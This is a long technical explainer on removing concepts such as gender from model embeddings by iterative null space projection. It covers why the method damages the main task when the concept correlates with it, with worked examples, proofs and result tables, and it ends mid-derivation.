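# Removing a concept by null space projection, and why it fails when the concept correlates with the main task

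## What it means to remove a concept from a trained model

Concept removal, or concept erasure, edits a trained model's internal representations so that a property of the input, such as a person's gender, no longer affects the model's predictions. Null space projection is a standard way to do this. It trains a simple classifier to recognise the property, then removes the component of the representation along the direction the classifier uses. The method takes little compute and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Its known weakness is that it can also remove useful information when the property correlates with what the model should predict, as gender does with many professions.

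The standard example also involves professions and gender. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 online biographies from 28 occupations for *Bias in Bios*. The first sentence of each biography names the occupation, and a classifier has to infer it from the rest of the text. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. A classifier using only which words occur in a biography correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Women therefore made up 11.6% of the surgeons it identified correctly, so a recruiter who relied on it would find proportionally fewer women.

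Deleting first names and pronouns from the text does not remove all information about gender. When De-Arteaga and colleagues tried it, the gap between men and women shrank but did not close. On a sample with equal numbers of men and women in every occupation, new classifiers still predicted gender from the cleaned text with 65.5% to 68.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Words such as "husband" and "mother" still indicated gender, and too many words correlate with gender to delete them all. Removal methods therefore change the representation inside the model instead of the text.

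A classifier of this kind has an encoder and a head. The encoder turns a biography into an embedding, a vector of typically several hundred numbers. The head, a single linear layer, computes weighted sums of those numbers and picks a profession. Predicting the profession is the main task, with label y_m, and gender is the concept, with label y_p. To test whether the embedding contains information about gender, researchers train a probe, a separate, usually linear classifier that predicts gender from the embedding. The probe plays no part in the model's own predictions. The parts of the embedding that change when the profession changes are the main-task features, z_m, and the parts that change when gender itself changes are the concept features, z_p.

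Researchers remove concepts to make models more robust as well as fairer. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model trained to tell cows from penguins on photographs where cows stand on grass and penguins in snow. The model may rely on the background and label a penguin on grass a cow. *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) studies a similar problem in text. In one of its four datasets, a collection of sentence pairs, words like "nobody" and "never" tend to appear with the label "contradiction", so a model can score well by detecting negation. These correlations are spurious, meaning that they hold in the training data but aren't part of the task, and a model that relies on them fails when they no longer hold.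 Researchers also remove concepts to test what a model relies on. If accuracy drops after they remove gender, they infer that the model was using it, but this inference is reliable only if the removal worked as intended.

### During training or afterwards

One can remove a concept during training or afterwards. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained an encoder and a head on tweets together with an adversary, a classifier trained to predict the author's race, gender or age from the embedding. Training adjusted the encoder to improve the head's predictions and worsen the adversary's. Post-hoc removal instead freezes the encoder of a trained model and inserts a fixed transformation between it and the head. Null space projection is a post-hoc method, which makes it attractive for large pre-trained models that few users can afford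 to retrain.

After the projection, the head receives embeddings that differ from those it was trained on, so researchers must choose whether to retrain it or keep it frozen. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) retrained it in *Null It Out*. On the biographies, with embeddings from the language model BERT, accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%, and the typical difference between the rates at which the classifier recognised men and women of the same profession fell from 0.184 to 0.095. Kumar and colleagues kept the head frozen in their main experiments. Freezing the head shows directly what the projection did to the features that the old classifier used. A retrained head can make up for some of the damage by using the features that remain, including concept features that the projection missed. It cannot recover the removed information because the projection has no inverse, as Ravfogel and Elazar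 point out in *Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP)*. Accuracy after removal is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the head was retrained.

### How strongly the labels go together

Whether removal goes well depends largely on how closely the main-task label tracks the concept label. Take just two professions, surgeon and nurse, and code the labels as +1 and −1: surgeon and man get +1, nurse and woman get −1. Kumar and colleagues define the predictive correlation κ as the share of examples on which the two labels agree:

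κ = Pr(y_m · y_p > 0).

The examples fall into four groups. When there are as many surgeons as nurses and as many men as women, κ determines the size of each group. The percentages are for κ = 0.8.

| | Man (y_p = +1) | Woman (y_p = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon (y_m = +1) | majority group, κ/2 = 40% | minority group, (1 − κ)/2 = 10% |
| Nurse (y_m = −1) | minority group, (1 − κ)/2 = 10% | majority group, κ/2 = 40% |

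"Majority" refers to the examples where the labels agree, which include female nurses but not male nurses. At κ = 0.5, all four groups are the same size, and knowing one label doesn't help predict the other. At κ = 1, the labels are identical and the minority groups are empty. Values below 0.5 need no separate treatment, because swapping the codes of one label turns them into values above 0.5.

For balanced labels κ translates directly into the ordinary correlation coefficient ρ. Each label then has mean 0 and variance 1, so ρ is simply the average of the product y_m · y_p. That product is +1 on a share κ of the examples and −1 on the rest, which gives

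ρ = κ − (1 − κ) = 2κ − 1.

A κ of 0.8 thus corresponds to ρ = 0.6. The formula fails when the labels are unbalanced, and κ can then be high even if the labels are uncorrelated. For example, if each label is +1 on 90% of the examples and the labels are independent, ρ is zero but the labels agree on 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of the examples. Elazar and Goldberg avoided this problem in their unbalanced dataset by keeping both labels balanced overall. In that dataset, 80% of the positive tweets came from men and 80% of the negative ones from women, so κ = 0.8.

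### Projection in two dimensions

Suppose that an embedding consists of only two numbers, z = (z_m, z_p), one for profession and one for gender. A linear probe has a weight vector w, and the sign of w · z is its prediction (leaving out the constant term). The null space of the probe is the set of all vectors for which w · z = 0. In two dimensions this is a line through the origin at right angles to w. The projection moves every embedding to the nearest point on that line:

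Pz = z − (w · z / w · w) w.

If the probe uses only the gender coordinate, then w = (0, 1), and the projection maps both (3, 2) and (3, −5) to (3, 0). Two surgeons who differed only in gender now have the same embedding, and their profession coordinate is still 3. The probe now outputs zero for everyone. If w also had a profession component, the projection would change the profession coordinate too, which is how removal can damage the main task.

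The "null space" in the name is the null space of the probe, which the projection keeps. The projection deletes the direction of w, which is called the projection's kernel or, confusingly, its null space. The line on which the outputs lie is the projection's range. In a real embedding with d dimensions, deleting one direction leaves a range of d − 1 dimensions, which can still hold many other traces of gender. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore repeat the step with a fresh probe each time, until a new probe does no better than chance. They call this procedure iterative null space projection, or INLP.

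### Two meanings of "removed"

People who say they have removed gender from an embedding may mean either that they deleted the features that gender causes or that nobody can predict gender from what is left. Papers often conflate these two meanings.

Kumar and colleagues take deletion as the goal and define the features by intervention. A feature belongs to the concept if changing the concept, and whatever in the input depends on it, would change the feature. For example, if the same surgeon's biography were rewritten about a woman, the numbers in the embedding that changed would be concept features. A removal succeeds when it eliminates those features and leaves the main-task features intact. If both aren't possible, Kumar and colleagues would rather leave some concept features than lose main-task features.

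Ravfogel and colleagues call a concept guarded against a class of classifiers if none of them can predict it better than a constant guess of the most frequent label. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) calls this linear guardedness when the classifiers are linear. The stricter form now in use requires that no linear predictor achieve a lower loss than a constant guess. *MUtE* (2026) goes further and requires full statistical independence between embedding and concept, which also rules out nonlinear prediction. It notes that an encoder that outputs the same vector for every input meets this requirement, so a removal method must also be judged by how much other information it preserves.

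At κ = 0.5 the two goals coincide, provided that the main-task features depend on gender only through profession. Delete the concept features, and all that a probe can still learn from the embedding is the profession, which is no clue to gender. Above 0.5 the goals part. A probe can now answer "man" for every surgeon and "woman" for every nurse, and it will be right on a share κ of the examples, even though not one concept feature remains. More generally, let the embedding identify the profession correctly with probability a, equally often in the majority and the minority groups. The guess about gender is then right with probability

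aκ + (1 − a)(1 − κ) = ½ + 2(a − ½)(κ − ½).

With κ = 0.8, a feature that always identifies the profession correctly predicts gender with 80% accuracy, and one that is right in 90% of cases predicts it with 74% accuracy. In this simple setting, gender prediction is at chance (50%) only if the labels do not correlate (κ = 0.5) or the embedding no longer holds the profession (a = 0.5).

Elazar and Goldberg had already faced this problem when they measured leakage. On their unbalanced tweets, a classifier could have scored well on gender just by predicting sentiment, so they trained and tested it on balanced data. This amounts to setting κ back to 0.5 for the measurement, so that the concept is again predictable exactly when its features are present.

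Recent experiments show that making a concept unpredictable can degrade useful features that depend on it. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) makes one useful feature depend more and more on the concept while two others stay independent of it. Its erasure method keeps prediction of the concept at chance level throughout. The independent features remain almost perfectly recoverable, but the dependent one degrades step by step, because keeping all of it would make the concept predictable again. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) uses DIAL-Mention, a dataset of tweets, and varies the share of examples whose task and concept labels agree. It compares methods by worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy over all combinations of the two labels. At a share of 0.50, where the labels are uncorrelated, its own method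 scores 68.18% and the best competitor 68.17%. Its own method leads at every stronger correlation. The comparison covers one dataset and was run by the method's inventors, but it suggests that the choice of method starts to matter when the labels correlate.

The right goal depends on the purpose. Someone who publishes embeddings and wants to keep gender private needs gender to be unpredictable from them, and has to accept losing useful features that correlate with it. Someone who wants a profession classifier to ignore gender only needs to remove the features that represent gender, and has no reason to remove a feature that recognises surgery just because most surgeons in the data are men.

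### Removal before 2020

The projection approach began with word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, took the differences between ten pairs such as "she" and "he", extracted the main direction these differences share, and removed the component along it from gender-neutral words. Elazar and Goldberg then tested the adversarial alternative and found that it left some of the information in place. In one run on tweets, the adversary predicted the author's race with 49.0% accuracy, no better than chance, but a new classifier of the same architecture, trained afterwards on the finished embeddings, reached 56.0%. A year later, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* that removing the single gender direction also left information behind. A nonlinear classifier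 could still tell formerly male-biased from formerly female-biased words with 88.88% accuracy, against 98.25% before the removal, and an automatic grouping of the most biased words into two clusters still matched gender at 92.5%, against 99.9%. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to words such as "receptionist" and "caregiver". Ravfogel and colleagues designed INLP in response to both results. It learns its directions from labelled data, as an adversary does, and deletes as many as necessary.

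## Running iterative null space projection

INLP requires the embeddings of a set of inputs and a concept label for each input. For a concept with two values, such as gender in the biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues' procedure has six steps.

1. Run the inputs through the frozen encoder and store the embeddings z with their concept labels y_p. Keep some of them aside for measuring accuracy.
2. Train a linear probe to predict y_p from z. Call its weight vector w.
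3. Compute the projection matrix P = I − ww^T/(w^T w), where I is the identity matrix. Pz is the embedding without its component along w.
4. Apply P to all the embeddings and train a new probe on the results.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with each new weight vector until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most frequent label, or until a fixed number of rounds is over.
6. Combine all the weight vectors into a single projection onto the intersection of their null spaces, which is the set of vectors for which every probe outputs zero. Insert this projection between the encoder and the head.

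Multiplying the matrices from all the rounds could replace step 6 if the weight vectors were always at right angles to each other. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that they are if the loss is convex and each probe starts from zero and learns by stochastic gradient descent. Every update then adds a multiple of a projected embedding, which has no component along any earlier w. Standard software doesn't always meet these conditions, and without right angles a later projection can undo an earlier one. Suppose the first probe has w = (1, 0) and the second has w = (1, 1). The first projection turns (x, y) into (0, y), and the second turns that into (−y/2, y/2). The first coordinate is no longer zero, so the first probe works again.

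To avoid this, Ravfogel and colleagues scale each w to length 1 and add up the matrices ww^T. If S is the sum, then z^T S z = Σ(w_i · z)² for any embedding z, which is zero only if every probe outputs zero. The null space of S is therefore the intersection of the probes' null spaces. They recompute this intersection in every round and project the original embeddings onto it, which also stops rounding errors from building up.

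Each round removes one dimension if the concept has two values. If it has more, the probe has one weight vector per value, and a round can remove up to that many dimensions. The final projection P adds no computation at inference, because a head with weight matrix W gives W(Pz) = (WP)z, so we can compute WP once and store it.

A projection also distorts the embeddings by only a limited amount. If w is scaled to length 1, the distance between two embeddings changes by at most the difference between their components along w, so two biographies with the same component stay exactly as far apart as before. But this limit doesn't protect the main task if w also carries information about the profession.

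### Why one direction is seldom enough

Projecting out a probe's direction disables that probe, but a new probe can often still predict the concept. One reason is that a probe gives less weight to noisy features, so its direction usually differs from the direction in which the two groups differ on average. Removing the probe's direction therefore leaves part of that average difference in place.

Suppose an embedding has two numbers. Men average +1 and women −1 on both, but the first has a variance of 1 within each group and the second a variance of 4. If the noise is normal and independent, the best linear probe weights each number by its difference in means divided by its variance, so w is proportional to (4, 1). The group means differ by (2, 2) before the projection and by about (−0.35, 1.41) after it. The best possible accuracy at predicting gender falls from 87% to about 65%. A second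 round would bring it down to 50%, but only by deleting the one remaining dimension. Projecting out the direction between the means, (1, 1), would have made the group means equal in one step. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one such mean projection protected word embeddings about as well as 35 rounds of INLP.

Ravfogel and colleagues ran those 35 rounds on 300-dimensional GloVe word embeddings. They labelled words by their position on the line from "she" to "he" and took the 7,500 most male-biased, the 7,500 most female-biased and 7,500 neutral words. Their probes were linear support vector machines (SVMs), which place the boundary between classes as far as possible from the nearest examples. At first, a linear classifier told male-biased from female-biased words with 100% accuracy. Ravfogel and Elazar report that removing the first learned direction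 lowered this to 86%. Accuracy was 54.4% after ten rounds and 49.3%, which is chance, after 35.

Hand-picked directions did much worse. Removing ten differences between pairs such as "woman" and "man" left accuracy at 80.7%. Removing just three, "he" minus "she", "John" minus "Mary" and "father" minus "mother", left it at 98.7%, even though the labels came from the "he" minus "she" direction. The embeddings evidently encode the same information in many directions, so it remains available after a few are removed.

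The 35 rounds did little visible harm to the rest of the embeddings. On SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people have rated for similarity, the correlation between the embeddings and the human ratings rose from 0.373 to 0.489, which Ravfogel and colleagues found surprising and could not fully explain. Some of the bias remained. Professions that had leaned towards one gender still tended to have neighbours that had leaned the same way, though the correlation between a profession's original leaning and that of its neighbours fell from 0.852 to 0.734.

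### Choosing the settings

The probe can be any linear classifier. Ravfogel and colleagues used SVMs for most of their experiments and logistic regression for one. The choice may matter little when a linear probe can separate the data perfectly, because unregularised logistic regression approaches the same maximum-margin solution as an SVM if it trains for long enough, as Kumar and colleagues note. Regularisation matters more. With few examples and many dimensions, a weakly regularised probe fits noise, and the projection then deletes directions unrelated to the concept. L2 regularisation penalises large weights. When it is very strong and the groups are equal in size, it pulls w towards the difference between the group means, which is exactly the direction to delete in the two-number example.

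For their classification experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues trained each probe on examples from a single main-task class, chosen at random in each round, although using the whole dataset would have been simpler. They did this because gender can be unpredictable across all biographies and still be predictable among nurses. Within one profession, a probe also can't improve its guess about gender by recognising the profession, an idea that later methods develop by balancing the data. However, each probe sees fewer examples, which is a problem for a profession with few men or few women.

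The projection belongs directly before a linear head, which can't recover a concept that a linear probe can't detect. A nonlinear layer might recover it, so if several nonlinear layers follow the projection, a failed linear probe at the point of removal is weak evidence that the model can no longer use the concept. The projection is also specific to the layer and data it was computed from. In *nullspace projection*, their code release, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) provide a matrix for layer 12 of BERT-base, computed from the biographies, and state that the linear layer after it needs retraining.

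The number of rounds needed varies from case to case. The *bias mitigators* in AllenNLP, a software library for language processing, use 35 rounds by default, the number from the word-embedding experiment. For the biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues ran between 100 and 300. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), a study of memorisation in language models, at most three rounds were needed to push the probe's accuracy below 10%. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used INLP to remove the information about whether a statement is correct from five language models, but a good deal of it remained after 32 rounds. A classifier's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random correct example above a random incorrect one, was still between 0.58 and 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. Removing the first direction lowered the AUC the most, and removing later ones lowered it less and less.

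Running many more rounds than necessary is risky because every round removes a dimension, whether or not it holds much of the concept. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) applied INLP to linguistic properties in BERT, whose embeddings have 768 dimensions. It removed 22 directions for the ends of phrases, a property with two values, and 738 for grammatical relations, which have 41. When 738 random directions were deleted as a control, BERT's accuracy at predicting words fell from 94.1% to 12.3%. Deleting a few random directions does little harm. In *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026), deleting 20 random directions lowered the probe's accuracy from 0.893 to 0.891, averaged over three models and seven concepts, while deleting 20 INLP directions lowered it to 0.669. A closed-form method lowered it to 0.663 by deleting one direction.

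The projections can stop when the probe's accuracy reaches chance or when main-task accuracy starts to drop. Chance is the share of the most frequent label, which is 50% only if the two labels are equally common. Elazar and colleagues stopped when the probe came within one percentage point of that share on held-out data. This rule is risky when the concept correlates with the main task and the probe trains on the whole dataset. If profession predicts gender, for example, getting a gender probe down to chance means removing profession as well. The second rule can increase a classifier's reliance on the concept, because Kumar and colleagues found that stopping early can have this effect, even though the rule appears to protect the main task.

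If the classifier will be deployed, it makes sense to retrain its head after the last round of projection. The accuracy with the old head is also worth recording, since retraining can hide part of the damage caused by the projection.

### Results on tweets and biographies

Ravfogel and colleagues tested the procedure on tweets in which they controlled the correlation between sentiment, the main task, and the author's race, the concept. The race labels distinguish African American English from Standard American English, and the sentiment labels come from emojis. They used 50,000 tweets for each sentiment and 50,000 for each race, and varied only the mix. In the 0.7 condition, 70% of the happy tweets and 30% of the sad ones were in African American English, so the ratio is the same as κ. The classifier was a small network on top of DeepMoji, an encoder trained to predict emojis. They applied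 INLP to the classifier's hidden layer and then retrained the final linear layer.

They measured bias by the true-positive-rate gap. The true-positive rate is the share of examples in a class that the classifier classifies correctly, and the gap is the difference in this rate between the two groups.

| κ | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76% | 75% | 0.19 | 0.16 |
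| 0.6 | 78% | 74% | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 0.7 | 81% | 66% | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 84% | 67% | 0.45 | 0.15 |

The gap shrinks in every row, but the loss in accuracy grows from one point at κ = 0.5 to 17 points at κ = 0.8. Some loss is expected, because accuracy before the removal rises with κ, probably because race becomes a better clue to sentiment, and a classifier that ignores race can't use that clue. But even if race explained the whole rise from 76% to 84%, removing it should only bring accuracy back to about 76%. Accuracy after INLP is 67%, nine points lower, which suggests that the projection also removed information about sentiment itself, although each probe was trained on tweets of a single sentiment.

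Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledged that the method hurts the main task more when the imbalance is high. They also called the number of rounds somewhat arbitrary and said it could be used to trade accuracy against bias. At κ = 0.8, accuracy barely fell during the first 180 rounds while the gap shrank considerably, and after that both fell faster. The 17-point loss is therefore partly due to when they stopped. The same choice may explain why the gap after removal is larger at 0.7 than at 0.8.

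The second test used 393,423 of the biographies and three kinds of embedding: word counts, sums of FastText word vectors, and BERT. The gap in this table is the root mean square of the gaps for all professions, which gives large gaps more weight.

| Embedding | Rounds | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 100 | 78.2% | 80.1% | 0.203 | 0.124 |
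| FastText | 150 | 78.1% | 73.0% | 0.184 | 0.089 |
| BERT | 300 | 80.9% | 75.2% | 0.184 | 0.095 |

With word counts, accuracy rose after the removal. A vocabulary has far more dimensions than the 100 that INLP removed, so most of the information about professions could remain. For BERT, 300 rounds can remove up to 39% of the dimensions. The gap fell by roughly 40% to 50% in all three cases. Before the removal, the classifier favoured women in professions with many women, and this pattern also weakened. With BERT, the correlation between the gap and the share of women fell from 0.883 to 0.470.

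With word counts, each word has its own weight in the head, so we can also see which words the projection affects. The four most affected were "ms.", "mr.", "his" and "her", but the top 100 also included "surgery", "nursing", "litigation" and "engineering", which are clues to a profession. Ravfogel and colleagues suggested that spurious correlations in the data might explain the words that seemed unrelated to gender. Accuracy rose, so changing these weights did no overall harm in this case. But the list is direct evidence that the directions a gender probe finds can contain features of the main task.

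### What the guarantee leaves out

INLP prevents only linear classifiers from recovering a concept. Ravfogel and colleagues found that after 35 rounds on the word embeddings, a linear classifier predicted gender no better than chance, but a neural network with one hidden layer still recovered it with 85.0% accuracy. This is possible because two groups can have the same average and still differ in other ways. If men's values on some feature spread more widely around the average than women's, the distance from the average helps predict gender, but a linear classifier can't compute that distance.

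A nonlinear classifier can also miss gender information that remains. On the same projected embeddings, an SVM with a radial basis function kernel, which can draw curved boundaries, did no better than chance. Someone who tried only this classifier would have concluded that gender was gone. Later methods target nonlinear information directly. *Shielded Representations* (2023) replaces the linear probe with a neural network and uses the network's gradients to move each embedding to a point where the network can no longer predict the concept. *MANCE* (2026) lists this method and Obliviator (2025) as the nonlinear counterparts to INLP.

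Even the linear guarantee holds only for data like the training data. Ravfogel and colleagues assume a large sample from the same distribution as the test data, which they say is hard to get in practice, and they leave users to verify the result. They add that INLP does not ensure fairness by measures such as demographic parity, which requires a classifier to give each outcome at the same rate to both groups. In their code release, they also urge users not to treat the projected word vectors as gender-neutral, because the labels behind them rest on one simple definition of gender association.

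## Why the probe's direction contains main-task features

When Ravfogel and colleagues removed gender from the biographies, the words whose weights changed most included "surgery" and "nursing". A gender probe would use such words because profession correlates with gender, and training rewards correct predictions regardless of the evidence used. Holstege and colleagues describe the same effect in images, where a probe for grassy backgrounds could respond to a cow's horns.

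Clearer concept features would not necessarily solve the problem. Kumar and colleagues proved that a probe may use profession to predict gender even when it could predict gender perfectly from the gender features alone. Their Lemma 3.1 gives conditions under which a probe puts weight on main-task features it doesn't need, and their Theorem 3.2 describes what null space projection then does to the embedding.

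### What the lemma assumes

The lemma concerns a linear probe on a frozen encoder, with two possible values for each label. It makes three assumptions about the embedding.

Assumption 3.1 is that the embedding is disentangled, meaning the main-task features z_m and the concept features z_p occupy separate coordinates, so no coordinate depends on both profession and gender.

Assumption 3.2 is that some linear classifier can predict gender correctly for every training example from z_p alone. Together with the first assumption, this is the best case for removal, because z_m and z_p are already separate and the probe can reach perfect training accuracy without z_m.

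Assumption 3.3 states the correlation in a narrower form than κ does. The clean probe is the best probe that uses only z_p. Its margin is the distance from its decision boundary to the nearest training example, and the examples at exactly that distance are its margin points. The assumption requires some linear function of z_m to predict gender correctly on these margin points, but not on the other examples. In the biographies, this condition holds if the margin points are all male surgeons and female nurses.

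The lemma also assumes that the embeddings are centred on zero, so that the probe needs no constant term, and that training yields the max-margin classifier, which an SVM finds directly and logistic regression only approaches. Under these conditions the trained probe has the form

c_p(z) = w_p · z_p + w_m · z_m, with w_m ≠ 0.

### Why tilting the probe widens its margin

The proof starts from the clean probe and shows that a slightly different probe has a larger margin. Let w_p be the clean probe's weight vector, scaled so that the margin points have a score of +1 or −1. Let ε be a vector of length 1 in the main-task coordinates for which ε · z_m has the correct sign on all the margin points. Assumption 3.3 guarantees that one exists. Kumar and colleagues then define a family of probes, one for each α between 0 and 1:

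c_α(z) = α (w_p · z_p) + ‖w_p‖ √(1 − α²) (ε · z_m).

The clean probe has α = 1, and lowering α tilts the probe towards the main-task features. The weight vector has the same length for every α, so a higher score for the correct label means a greater distance from the boundary.

If the probe tilts slightly and gives the main-task features z_m a small weight δ (in units of ‖w_p‖), the weight on z_p falls by only about δ²/2. For example, a weight of 0.1 on z_m lowers α from 1 to 0.995. On the margin points, ε · z_m has the correct sign, so for a small enough tilt the gain exceeds the loss and all of these points move away from the boundary.

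Other examples may move closer to the boundary, since ε · z_m can have the wrong sign for them. But they started farther away, and a small enough tilt keeps all of them beyond the old margin. The tilted probe therefore has a larger margin than the clean one, so max-margin training cannot end with the clean probe. The proof shows that the weight on z_m isn't zero but gives no minimum for it, so the weight could be too small to matter.

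The same argument works with the two labels swapped. A profession classifier can learn to use gender even if the profession features alone would give it perfect accuracy, which is one reason trained models have concepts to remove.

### A four-point example

Four embeddings with two coordinates each are enough to show the effect. The first coordinate is z_m, positive for surgeons and negative for nurses, and the second is z_p, positive for men and negative for women. The encoder represents gender three times as strongly in the minority groups, which could happen if biographies stated gender more explicitly when it was unusual for the profession.

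| Example | Embedding (z_m, z_p) | Distance from the clean probe's boundary | Distance from the max-margin probe's boundary | After one projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male surgeon | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.41 | (0, 0) |
| Female nurse | (−1, −1) | 1 | 1.41 | (0, 0) |
| Male nurse | (−1, 3) | 3 | 1.41 | (−2, 2) |
| Female surgeon | (1, −3) | 3 | 1.41 | (2, −2) |

The clean probe, with weights (0, 1), predicts gender perfectly with a margin of 1. Its margin points are the male surgeon and the female nurse, and z_m has the correct sign for gender on both. The conditions of the lemma therefore hold, so some tilted probe must have a larger margin. Every α between 0.6 and 1 gives such a probe. The margin is largest at α = 0.71, where the weights are (1, 1)/√2 and the margin is √2, or 1.41. No probe of length 1 can have a larger margin, because the male surgeon, at (1, 1), is never farther than √2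 from the probe's boundary.

This probe uses profession as much as gender, so projecting out its direction moves both majority points to zero. A head that predicts profession from z_m can then no longer distinguish the male surgeon from the female nurse. The projection was also unnecessary, because the max-margin classifier for profession on these four points has weights (1, 0) and therefore already ignored gender.

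After the first round, the male nurse and the female surgeon still lie on opposite sides of zero, so a new probe can predict their gender along the one remaining direction. A second round projects out that direction, which sends all four embeddings to (0, 0).

If the encoder instead represents gender equally strongly in all four groups, the male nurse moves to (−1, 1) and the female surgeon to (1, −1). All four points are then at distance 1 from the clean probe's boundary, so all four are margin points. Any weight on z_m that moves the male surgeon away from the boundary brings the male nurse closer. The clean probe is therefore the max-margin probe, and the projection deletes only gender. Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that, when z_p is a single number, the probe uses main-task features if and only if they predict the concept on the clean probe's margin points.

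The tilt grows steadily between these two arrangements. With the male nurse at (−1, t) and the female surgeon at (1, −t), the max-margin probe points along ((t − 1)/2, 1) for t between 1 and 3. At t = 1.2, the weight on profession is a tenth of the weight on gender. Removing only gender therefore requires an exact balance that real data will rarely have.

Training the probe for uniform margins, so that every example has the same score for its correct label, could keep main-task features out of its direction, but only if the encoder represents the concept equally strongly in every example. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) proposes this kind of training. It studies a linear task in which one feature determines the label and a second, the shortcut, merely correlates with it. It proves that max-margin training makes a classifier depend more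 on the shortcut than on the reliable feature, whereas training for uniform margins makes it use only the reliable feature in this task. Uniform margins would not help with the four points in the table, because the tilted probe already has a margin of 1.41 on every example, while the clean probe has margins of 1 and 3.

### What the projection does to the embedding

Theorem 3.2 follows a tilted probe through the rounds of INLP. For an embedding of two numbers and a probe of length 1 with weights (w_m, w_p), the profession coordinate after one projection is

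z_m′ = w_p² z_m − w_m w_p z_p.

If w_m is zero, the profession coordinate stays the same. Otherwise the new coordinate contains gender, and a frozen head that previously ignored gender now uses it. Kumar and colleagues call this mixing. For example, suppose we apply the projection for the earlier probe, (1, 1)/√2, to two more surgeons, a man at (1, 3) and a woman at (1, −3). Both start with a profession coordinate of 1. The projection changes the woman's to 2 and the man's to −1, so the head labels him a nurse. The projection has made a fair classifier unfair, which is why stopping INLP early can increase a model's reliance on the concept.

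According to the theorem, later rounds cannot reverse the mixing, because a projection has no inverse. This proves only that no later step can restore the whole original embedding. The profession may still be recoverable if other coordinates also represent it, but an embedding with only two coordinates has no others to use.

The theorem also covers a probe with no weight on z_p. Projecting out its direction would leave the concept untouched and damage the main-task features, or delete them if z_m is a single number. Kumar and colleagues consider this case very unlikely, but the lemma's assumptions make it impossible, because the tilting argument also works in the other direction. By Assumption 3.2, some linear function of z_p has the correct sign on every example, so adding a little weight on it always widens the margin. The case becomes realistic when the encoder barely represents the concept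 and the assumption therefore fails. Profession is then the only thing in the embedding that predicts gender, and the probe's direction contains only main-task features.

According to the last part of the theorem, all embeddings eventually shrink to zero if new probes keep finding new directions, because each projection shortens every embedding that has a component along the new direction. This is true even of random projections, since d independent directions span a d-dimensional space. It is a danger for INLP because the procedure continues as long as main-task features still help a probe predict gender.

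### Why a stronger correlation does more damage

Kumar and colleagues found that INLP damages the main task faster at higher κ, but the lemma alone doesn't imply this. A max-margin probe depends on where the examples lie, not how many there are. In the table's arrangement, a thousand copies of each majority point and one copy of each minority point give κ = 0.999 and the probe (1, 1)/√2. Equal numbers give κ = 0.5 and the same probe. If the minority points are instead at (−1, 1) and (1, −1), the probe is clean for both sets of counts.

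*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) examines why linear classifiers rely on spurious features even when another feature predicts the label perfectly. In one experiment, the researchers trained max-margin classifiers to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9, and added a two-valued feature that imitated a background colour. They then tested the classifiers on data in which the correlation between colour and label was reversed. Accuracy was lower when the correlation had been stronger in training. The researchers attribute such failures to a geometric and a statistical skew in the data.

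Geometric skew concerns the positions of the examples. The proof for geometric skew assumes that a classifier needs larger weights to separate a larger dataset, which means a smaller margin. This is plausible because a larger sample is more likely to include examples close to the boundary. At high κ the majority groups are much larger than the minority groups, so the examples nearest the boundary tend to come from the majority. On those examples the main-task features predict the concept, as Assumption 3.3 requires. Kumar and colleagues' lemma drops the condition on dataset size and two others, so it is more general, but it no longer relates the result to κ.

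The statistical skew arises because training stops long before the probe reaches the max-margin solution. With minority points at (−1, 1) and (1, −1), the max-margin probe is clean, but logistic regression starting from zero weights takes its first step along (2κ − 1, 1), which is (0.6, 1) at κ = 0.8. Further training reduces this tilt very slowly, because the weight on z_m settles near ½ ln(κ/(1 − κ)), or 0.69, while the weight on z_p grows only logarithmically. With a step size of 1, the weight on z_m is still about 10% of the weight on z_p after 1,000 steps and about 5% after a million. At κ = 0.5, there is never any tilt. On their real datasets, Kumar and colleagues trained each probe for a single pass through the data.

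### A model with noise

The direction of that first step is also the difference between the average embeddings of men and women, which makes it simple to calculate how the damage depends on κ. The model below is illustrative and does not come from a published experiment. Both labels are balanced, and each feature equals its label, +1 or −1, plus independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. A head that predicts the profession from z_m alone is right 97.7% of the time, whatever κ is.

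Among men, the gender feature averages 1. A share κ of the men are surgeons, so the profession feature averages 2κ − 1, which is the correlation coefficient ρ. For women both averages have the opposite sign. The difference between the two class means therefore points along (ρ, 1), and projecting it out turns the profession coordinate into

z_m′ = (z_m − ρ z_p)/(1 + ρ²).

The frozen head still uses the sign of this coordinate. In the majority groups gender now counts against the correct profession, and the average of z_m − ρ z_p shrinks to 1 − ρ for a male surgeon. In the minority groups gender counts in favour of it, and the average for a female surgeon rises to 1 + ρ. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5√(1 + ρ²) in both cases. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the accuracy is

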